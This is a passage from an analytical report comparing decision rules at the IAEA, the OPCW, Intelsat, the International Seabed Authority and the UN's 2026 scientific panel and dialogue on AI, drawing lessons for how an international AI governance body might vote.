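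On September 9, 2026, the IAEA board finally asked the director general to report Iran to the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran UN Security Council* (2026) distinguishes the old question of the uranium traces from the newer dispute over access to the bombed sites. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This time Russia and China were not going to support sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

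### What inspectors can see now

In November 2026, IAEA inspectors had access to almost none of Iran's important nuclear sites. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency no longer knows where the uranium is and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some nuclear material. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025.

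The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical reason prevents the inspectors from returning, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. Iran answers that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces threats of more attacks. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 28, 2026, so the threat is real, but Iran also has an interest in keeping others uncertain about its uranium.

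Diplomacy has not restored access so far. In June 2026, Grossi expected inspections to resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). In October, he asked Iran at the Security Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

### Two thirds of everyone, and an inspection that is hard to stop

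The OPCW's founders modelled it partly on the IAEA but made accusations harder to pass. Its 193 members meet in a Conference and elect a 41-seat Executive Council by region. The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance. If members cannot agree, the chair delays the vote by 24 hours for more talks, after which a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so abstentions count against a proposal, as at CERN.

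That difference would have mattered at the IAEA. The table applies the OPCW's two thresholds to the agency's votes. Two thirds of its board is 24 members.

| IAEA vote | Votes for | Share of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast | Two thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, February 2006 | 27 | 90% | passes | passes |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 74% | passes | fails |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 86% | passes | fails |
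| Iran, September 2026 | 23 | 88% | passes | fails by one vote |

Russia and China supported only the first of these resolutions, the only one that led to sanctions. A stricter voting rule might have pushed the sponsors to find wording that more members could accept, or it might have kept the board from responding to the inspectors' findings at all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's founding treaty, reverses the voting rule for challenge inspections. Any member that suspects a violation can request one at short notice at any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Council members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. The host may still protect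 secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or papers.

On paper this rule is very strong for rivals, because a great power could not block an inspection with a veto or a few allies. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal what its spies know, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The other side can also respond with its own request. The United States and China would have the same reasons to hesitate if an AI treaty let either send inspectors to the other's computing sites.

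### The 2018 vote to name the users

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW's Executive Council approved a plan to destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons by consensus, because Russia and the United States had already negotiated the terms. Reports of further attacks soon followed. OPCW inspectors could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but could not say who. From 2015 a joint team of the UN and the OPCW had the power to assign responsibility, and it blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group. The team's mandate came from the Security Council, where Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

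Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. They gathered the support of a third of the members, enough to force a special session of the Conference. On June 27, 2018, the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among the 24 that voted against it.

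Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the Conference was in effect rewriting the convention. The second objection was important because any member can defeat an amendment to the convention by voting against it at an amendment conference. If the proposal was an amendment, Russia could have stopped it alone, but if it merely carried out the existing text, a two-thirds majority was enough. Supporters said the Conference already had authority to ensure compliance. They had a fairly good case, because the convention's rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information, such as impurities in a sample, that might help identify a weapon's origin, although naming a perpetrator goes further than reporting this kind of evidence.

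That November, Russia and China proposed a group of experts to examine whether the new task was compatible with the convention, and the Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. The members could have sought an opinion from the International Court of Justice, with the General Assembly's permission, but did not, so the majority decided the limits of its own powers. An AI treaty that combines majority votes with a veto over amendments should specify who decides which rule applies, or its members will argue over that first.

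### The budget and Syria's vote

The new investigators needed money, so the dispute moved to the budget. The OPCW had usually adopted its budget by consensus, but the Conference adopted it by a vote of 99 to 27 in November 2018 and 106 to 19 a year later. If the rules had required consensus, Russia could have blocked funding for the whole organization, including routine inspections it did not oppose, to stop one team.

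The team published its first report in April 2020 and concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. By early 2024 it had blamed the air force for two more attacks and Islamic State for another. Syria's government rejected the findings and never let the team into the country, so the investigators relied on samples, satellite images, expert analysis and interviews outside Syria.

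In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. The decision received 29 votes, one more than it needed. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and nine members abstained. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. It had never done this to a member before. Syria remained bound by the convention, and inspectors still visited some of its sites.

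In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time since the organisation began work in 1997. Members gave its region's five seats to other countries. The IAEA's designated seats make such a defeat much less likely. Neither the United States nor China would readily accept inspections from an AI body that could vote it off the council overseeing those inspections.

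### Did voting protect the inspectors?

Supporters of voting can argue that, under consensus, Russia could have blocked every finding against Iran since 2022 and kept the OPCW from naming anyone in Syria. Inspectors could still have gathered evidence, but their organization could not have drawn a conclusion from it. Governments planning an attack with banned weapons would then have had less to fear from an investigation.

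Opponents argue that inspectors need cooperation more than they need resolutions. After the IAEA's board passed a resolution by 21 votes to three in June 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna called the agency "instrumentalized by warmongers" and complained that the agency could not even express concern about the attacks on Iran, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister asked whether the board was again providing political cover for attacks. No good evidence shows that the 2025 resolution caused Israel's attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. Still, a government will be reluctant to show its most sensitive sites to a body whose leading members may bomb them.

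Requiring consensus would not have guaranteed cooperation either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a joint commission that decided only by consensus. Russia still halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the convention because it might have exposed proprietary information, and that a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected under the convention.

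The OPCW did not have good relations with the outvoted governments before its members began to outvote them on attribution, either. In April 2018, two months before the special session, the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack into the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby, and expelled them. That month, inspectors also waited for days to reach the site of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian and Russian forces controlled.

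The opponents are probably right that repeated votes reduce cooperation somewhat, as Iran's removal of the cameras suggests. Their claim that consensus would have kept the sites open is weaker, since access depends mainly on the host government and on whether the country is under attack. Voting did protect the inspectors' budget and their ability to reach conclusions. This had some practical value after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new Syrian authorities invited the OPCW in, and its inspectors arrived with more than a decade of records on what the old government had failed to declare.

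## Intelsat and the International Seabed Authority: votes for the leading state

The United States has one vote on the IAEA's board, the same as Niger. It started with 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the organization founded in 1964 that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, offered the United States a reserved seat in 1994 but no extra votes. The United States never became a full member, and since 2025 it has been preparing to license seabed mining by itself.

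The United States needed partners for satellite telephone calls in a way that it does not need them for mining, and this probably affected its decisions about joining at least as much as the votes did. The two cases therefore give the founders of an AI body limited evidence that a state able to act alone will join only if its votes reflect its lead.

### Intelsat's interim rule

When the United States began talks with European governments, it was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites, according to the US Department of State's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*. Forethought thinks the United States could have built a system alone but gave up some control for the good publicity of an international one. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but an international service required foreign consent, because a call also needs a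 ground station at the other end and the state ran the telephones in most of Europe.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out Intelsat's founding terms. Each of the 19 countries in the annex had a quota that determined its share of both the costs and the votes. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Vatican City 0.05. Comsat, a private company set up under an act of Congress, held the American votes and also managed the system.

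The committee in charge had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters, and the United States had that majority alone. Fourteen matters needed more, including the choice of satellites, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches. For these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held:

61 + 12.5 = 73.5

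The other members together had 39 votes, so the United States could veto anything on the list. An American proposal needed 12.5 of those votes, so it failed only if members with more than 26.5 votes withheld their support.

After 60 days without a decision, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes, and blocking took more than 30.5. The lower margin applied only to building and launching the first satellites, including the system meant to cover most of the globe by late 1967. For charges and members' quotas, the margin stayed at 12.5 regardless of the delay.

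| Members that refuse | Votes | Can block in the first 60 days | Can block after day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | yes | yes |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | no | no |
| Those three, Canada and Australia | 27.1 | yes | no |
| All European members | 30.5 | yes | no |
| All European members and Canada | 34.25 | yes | yes |

The lower margin was probably set at 8.5 votes on purpose, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many. If the Europeans used their 30.5 votes together, they could delay the first satellites for two months, but the United States could then go ahead with the support of the other three countries. Britain's support alone would not have been enough, because it had only 8.4 votes.

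Europe's power to block also shrank as Intelsat grew, because each newcomer's quota came proportionally out of the existing ones. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they could supply the full 12.5 together with Canada, Australia and Japan. The American majority was safer. The treaty capped the newcomers' combined quotas at 17%, so admitting them could not push the American share below

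61 × 0.83 = 50.6%

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were supposed to be temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later. But the interim treaty had no expiry date and stayed in force until a replacement took effect, so delay favoured the United States. The replacement took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim terms also required the committee to spread contracts among members' own industries, roughly in proportion to their quotas, when bids were otherwise comparable.

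### How the American vote shrank

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), based each member's investment share on its use of the satellites, and most of that share counted as votes. The American share could therefore fall without a vote as other countries made more calls. In the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block any redistribution of votes. An AI body could copy Intelsat's automatic adjustment if its members agreed on what to measure. That would be difficult, since governments can hide or exaggerate their computing power much more easily than their use of a shared satellite.

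A Board of Governors with about twenty seats now ran Intelsat. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others split any excess equally. The board could approve a substantive matter if at least four governors with two thirds of the weighted votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, regardless of their share of the votes. A governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone but needed three others to block the second, so the United States no longer had an individual veto.

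Two other bodies, one for governments and one for telephone operators, gave each member one vote and decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. They dealt with general policy, amendments and rules on access, but could not interfere with the board's powers, so small countries had an equal vote on principles but much less say over spending. During the 1970s, an international director general replaced Comsat as manager.

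The United States could still act outside Intelsat. A member planning a separate international satellite system had to consult the organization, but the assembly of member governments could only make a recommendation. In 1984, President Reagan cleared the way for private American systems to compete with Intelsat. Weighted votes had helped bring the United States into the organization, but they did not commit it to keeping Intelsat as the world's only system.

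### The Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, since the treaty was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. Although it was the only country with a space programme comparable to that of the United States, it had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had a very small vote in a system that an American company managed. It stayed out, and in 1968 it and seven allies proposed their own network, Intersputnik. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo from that November, accepted that the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from offering Intersputnik to other countries but advised against making this easier.

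Intersputnik's voting rules were much more equal than Intelsat's. Under its founding agreement, as amended in 1996, each member has one vote, and the board seeks unanimity before deciding by a two-thirds majority. But the headquarters were in Moscow, and until the end of 1973 the network relied on satellite channels that the Soviet Union provided for free. A CIA memorandum predicted that the Soviet Union would set the main policies anyway because it had a monopoly on the rockets and spacecraft. Similarly, if one member supplied all of an AI body's computing power, it could set the body's main policies even if every member had an equal vote.

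China joined Intelsat in August 1977, after Taiwan had withdrawn and several years after President Nixon's visit to Beijing. The Soviet Union joined only in 1991, the year it dissolved. In both cases, relations with the United States had improved first. Intelsat, which is sometimes suggested as a model for a joint AI project, is evidence of how a leading state and its allies can share control. Its weighted votes did not bring in the Soviet Union, the United States' main rival, while the two were competing, and may have helped to keep it out.

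### The Seabed Authority's four chambers

Most American allies belong to the International Seabed Authority, and so do China and Russia. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea established the Authority and treats deep seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind. The United States and most other industrial countries objected to its mining provisions. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the convention, and all but one were developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994).

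By then, governments had spent four years renegotiating the mining provisions, which led to the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994). The Authority's 36-seat Council must first seek consensus. If all efforts fail, it can decide most matters of substance by two thirds of the votes cast, as long as the decision is "not opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". A chamber that splits evenly therefore does not stop a decision, although Forethought describes the rule as requiring every chamber to vote in favour.

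Three of the chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and major exporters of those minerals from mines on land. The fourth chamber consists of the Council's other developing countries. The remaining developed countries on the Council belong to no chamber, but their votes count towards the two-thirds majority.

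The chamber vote does not apply to every decision. Article 161 of the 1982 convention requires consensus for a few decisions, including the rules for mining, and the 1994 agreement kept that requirement. For individual mining plans, the agreement makes rejection harder than approval. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, reviews each plan and can recommend it by a simple majority. The plan is then approved unless the Council rejects it within 60 days, or within a longer period if the Council sets one.

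| Council decision | Rule | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the rules for mining | consensus | one member |
| Most other matters of substance | consensus, then two thirds of votes cast, with no chamber opposed | three members of a four-seat chamber |
| Rejecting a plan that the experts recommend | two thirds of votes cast, including a majority in each chamber | two members of a four-seat chamber |

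These rules would protect a mining company's investment well once the Authority had adopted a mining code, but any Council member can block the code itself. An AI body could have the same problem if it let experts approve individual models by majority but required consensus for the standard they apply.

Chambers protect groups with a common economic interest. If the United States joined the Seabed Authority, it would share the consumers' chamber with Russia, and probably with China and another large importer. It would need the support of two of them to block a decision, and they might well agree with it about the price of nickel. A chamber of leading AI developers that included both the United States and China could protect their common interest in commercial secrets, but neither country could use it alone to block a decision that mainly benefited the other.

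### What the United States was offered

The 1994 agreement removed most of what the Reagan administration had objected to in 1982. Members no longer had to finance the Authority's own mining company, and miners no longer had to transfer technology to it or to developing countries. The agreement also dropped limits on production and a procedure that might have let other members change the mining system without American consent.

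The United States also got a reserved seat. One place in the consumers' chamber belongs to the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, November 16, 1994, if that state wants it. The date is fixed, so the seat would stay American even if China's economy became larger. The Finance Committee offered even more influence. The Assembly, where every member has a vote, and the Council can make decisions that involve money only on this committee's recommendation. The five largest contributors have seats on the committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions, and it decides matters of substance by consensus. If the United States had joined the Authority, it could therefore have blocked the budget alone.

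The Clinton administration signed the agreement in July 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. The United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until that status expired in 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. Approval requires two thirds of the senators present, and 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition in 2012, just enough to defeat it.

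### Were the votes the reason?

Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the Authority because the members would not agree to weighted voting. The claim has some support, since American opponents of the convention complained that other members could outvote the United States, and the chamber rule gives it no individual veto over ordinary decisions.

The evidence against the claim is stronger. Several American presidents, from both parties, supported joining under the existing voting rule. The senators who opposed joining had objections that a larger vote would not have removed, such as the general loss of sovereignty, lawsuits in international tribunals, and a duty to pay the Authority a share of revenue from oil and gas far offshore. Germany, Japan and Britain, which had also stayed out before 1994, joined within a few years without weighted votes. A larger American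 vote in the Authority might have won over a few senators, which could have been enough with 34 opposed, but the voting rule was probably not the main obstacle.

The United States also needed the Authority less than it needed Intelsat. Its companies could collect minerals in the middle of the Pacific without foreign partners, though they wanted legal title that buyers and banks would accept. Training a frontier AI model is similar, because a government or company with enough chips can do it without asking other countries. Getting other countries to accept the same safety tests requires their cooperation, as an international telephone network does, so a leading state may be more willing to share control over the tests.

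### A missing mining code and American licences

The Authority has issued [31 exploration contracts] but no permission to mine commercially.

That count comes from *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The Council has been negotiating a mining code for about a decade. It met in July 2026 and postponed the code again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

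The 1994 agreement includes a provision meant to prevent such a delay. If a member's company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan, that member can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and can approve it provisionally. The Pacific island state of Nauru made this request in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Members disagree about whether the Council would have to approve a plan submitted before the code is finished, and no company has yet submitted one.

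The consensus rule makes the deadlock easy to sustain, but it is not the only cause. Forty-six countries want a pause in seabed mining because of the environmental risks, as Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. If thirteen of them sat on the Council, they could block the code even under a two-thirds rule.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles those applications under a 1980 American law. The agency argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this, according to UA.News' *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km*.

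Companies have responded quickly. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a mineral-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, American applications and two older licences cover about 963,000 square kilometres, an area nearly 80% as large as the one the Authority has under contract there. Some of the claims overlap with areas the Authority has under contract or has reserved for developing countries.

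Commercial mining has not begun anywhere. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) describes the United States as having begun to license commercial recovery, but that seems premature. In September, *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported that the government planned to issue its first permits within months. A NOAA official at an industry conference in Japan was more cautious and promised the first commercial permit within twelve months (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

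Mathlouthi argues that customary international law requires the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts, even though it has not joined the Authority. Sediment stirred up by mining can drift from an American licence area into one where another country holds a contract. Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's Council ask for an advisory opinion on these duties, which would not require the United States to join. The opinion would not be binding. The Authority's members have no vote on American permits, and the United States, as an observer, has no vote on the mining code.

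## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. China voted in favor, although it was also promoting its own separate organization.

The panel's companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, established both. Governments had agreed in September 2024 to create them, as part of a broader agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The panel summarizes scientific evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and participants in the Dialogue discuss policies but don't adopt rules, so neither body requires much of a government that disagrees with it.

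### Choosing forty experts

The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give these nominations "due consideration" but does not have to accept them. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reports.

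No more than two members of the UN panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. American and Chinese experts hold a tenth of the seats, although companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Neither country has a reserved seat or a veto, whereas Intelsat's founders gave the leading state most of the votes.

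The panel's members include an Indian and a Pakistani, and an Israeli and an Iranian. They first met on March 3, 2026, three days after the United States went to war with Iran, and still released a report that July. This is modest evidence that scientists can keep working together while their governments fight. The evidence would be stronger if the Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, did not teach at an American university, because a scientist living in Tehran might have found it much harder to take part.

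Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish them, and it has no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion.

### What the Dialogue may produce

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaign groups may attend along with governments. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The summary is not binding. Governments do not have to approve it, so it needs no decision rule and no member can veto it.

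The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a slightly larger task. Its co-chairs are to consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution does not specify how much agreement is required. If the co-chairs aim for consensus, as seems likely, the United States could hold up a text much more easily than it could hold up the panel.

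### Four versions of the text

Governments negotiated the resolution through several drafts, three of which are compared here. Revision 2, titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dates from June 2025. Revision 3 followed on June 24 and revision 4 on July 17.

| Version | Limit to non-military AI | Most members allowed | Disclosure of interests | What governments would work out |
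|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | describes only the Global Digital Compact | no limit by country or employer | encouraged | a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3 | covers the resolution | two per nationality | required | a separate resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4 | covers the resolution and the activities of both bodies | two per affiliation | required | a negotiated declaration |
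| Adopted text | same as revision 4 | two per nationality or affiliation | required | common understandings, through consultations |

Revisions 3 and 4 tightened the exclusion of military AI. Under revision 2, the panel could have argued that the words "non-military domain" described an earlier agreement and did not limit its own work. Revision 3 applied the limit to the resolution, but the panel might still have claimed that the limit did not cover its later reports. Revision 4 removed that argument by extending the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The adopted text kept this wording almost unchanged.

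The exclusion is in the preamble, where UN resolutions normally give background and reasons instead of instructions. A panel that wanted a wider mandate might have argued that the exclusion was therefore not binding, but this one has treated it as an explicit limit.

Over the same weeks, governments scaled back what they would negotiate. Revision 3 called for consultations on a full resolution, while the adopted text calls only for consultations on common understandings. The drafts do not identify which governments asked for these changes. Both changes probably made it easier for every government to let the resolution pass, and on August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote.

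### What the panel cannot study

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it does not address military uses of AI or lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. The panel can still study misuse by private groups, but the report lists the chemical and biological threat from these groups among the subjects on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions.

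This draws the boundary according to who uses a model, although the capability may be the same. A model that could help a terrorist group make a pathogen could also help a government laboratory make one. The panel may assess the first danger, and much of what it learns would apply to the second. It therefore loses less information about what models can do than about how governments use them. It cannot assess how quickly armies are adopting AI, how reliably AI chooses targets, or whether military competition leads governments to accept weaker safety testing. These may be the most important questions for security rivals.

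The resolution does not define "military purposes", so some cases are hard to classify. The panel's report discusses criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. An intelligence agency might use the same model to break into a foreign power grid, and governments could easily disagree about whether that is military. SAARC's charter likewise does not define "contentious".

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, presented the report to journalists. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he warned that economic and military power could become tools of domination if AI capabilities keep growing exponentially. The panel can examine only the economic part of that warning.

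### The American vote

The Assembly voted on the list of 40 members on February 12, 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

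The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not cast a vote. This did not affect the result, because the Assembly's rule counts only votes for and against. If the list had needed the support of two thirds of all members, as some decisions do at CERN, it would have fallen 12 votes short of the required 129. Under consensus, the United States alone could have blocked it.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticized the selection as "nontransparent", the Inquirer reports.

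The panel has no authority over anyone and is not allowed even to recommend a policy, so the objection about ceding authority does not fit it well. The objection makes more sense as a worry that governments could later use the panel's findings to justify binding rules, which the 2027 review gives them an occasion to propose. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The Secretary-General worked from published criteria, but the Assembly voted on his list as a whole, so a government with doubts about one candidate could not reject that person alone.

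Ukraine was in that position. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a large state-owned bank. It could not abstain on him alone, so it abstained on all 40 experts. The war thus affected the vote on a scientific panel despite the military exclusion, but Ukraine's abstention did not delay the appointments.

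Keeping weapons off the agenda did not satisfy the United States either, because its stated objections were about civilian AI. If a government regards the most capable commercial models as strategic assets, excluding weapons removes only part of the rivalry. The same administration had let the resolution pass six months earlier. Perhaps it expected different members, or cared more once the panel was about to start work.

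### How forty scientists agreed on a report

The panel wrote its Preliminary Report in about a month and a half and released it on July 1, 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than scientists can measure them and that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

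Resolution 79/325 has no rule for how the panel adopts a report. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures. The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, described a stricter standard at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on".

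The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports that the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, which leaves the threshold unclear. Under Ressa's standard, any one of the 40 members could remove a warning. A broad consensus lets the panel keep a finding that two or three members reject, but readers then need to know who disagreed and why.

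Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize this vagueness in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They argue that the panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its report smooths them over. They also found no individual declarations of interest, and no amounts or conditions for the funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, only that outsiders cannot check. The panel could easily remedy this by publishing a threshold for consensus and a procedure for minority views, which it could do without asking any government.

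Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its scientists write long reports, and governments then approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Approval is by consensus, so one persistent objector can weaken a sentence or keep it out, although scientists attend to ensure the summary still matches the full report. In 2014, governments deleted a summary's figures showing emissions by country income group, but the full report kept them. The process is slow and makes summaries more cautious, but a government that has approved every line cannot easily dismiss the summary later.

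The AI panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. Bengio said that people familiar with the climate panel had advised this because mixing evidence with political preferences distorts the evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would seek consensus on the report but could approve or amend it by a two-thirds vote. This would have given governments a stake in the findings without giving any one of them a veto. It would also have let a large bloc rewrite a finding it disliked, and with this extra step the panel could hardly have finished its report in six weeks.

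The panel is independent of governments, but its report still comes close to recommending a policy. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. This favours the panel's own parent organization, which a government that suspects the UN of overreach will notice.

### Geneva in July 2026

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, alongside a large AI summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The panel's report was meant to give governments a common starting point. El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs. Under the resolution, the co-chairs would summarize the discussion, with no vote and no negotiated declaration.

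That process could decide little, as events in the United States had just shown. In June, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make the American developer Anthropic disable two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount, and ended around the time of the panel's launch. The other members of the UN had no say in the US government's decisions to impose and lift it. When a journalist asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, they replied that recommendations were not their role.

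### What the majority could and could not provide

The Assembly outvoted the United States to appoint the panel's members and give it a recognized place from which to address 193 governments. This has some value for the many countries that cannot test frontier models themselves. American opposition has done the panel little harm so far, because its task is to analyse existing research and it can read published papers without anyone's permission. Two American scientists sit on the panel even though their government voted against the list of members.

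A majority vote cannot give the panel information that developers withhold. Ressa acknowledged at the launch that developers can see how their systems behave in real use, while everyone else depends on what developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but draws heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. If the Assembly asked the panel to examine unreleased models, the panel would need help from American companies and probably from the American government, which even a vote of 192 to one would not secure.

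The majority vote could not make the United States heed the panel, either. Ressa argued that the report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it avoids prescribing policy. The US administration called the panel an overreach and is unlikely to rely on it publicly, but US allies may, and a later administration could use the findings without rejoining anything. Requiring consensus on the members might have won more American support, but it might equally have prevented the panel from forming. For a body that only collects and assesses published evidence, appointment by majority seems worth losing one government's approval.

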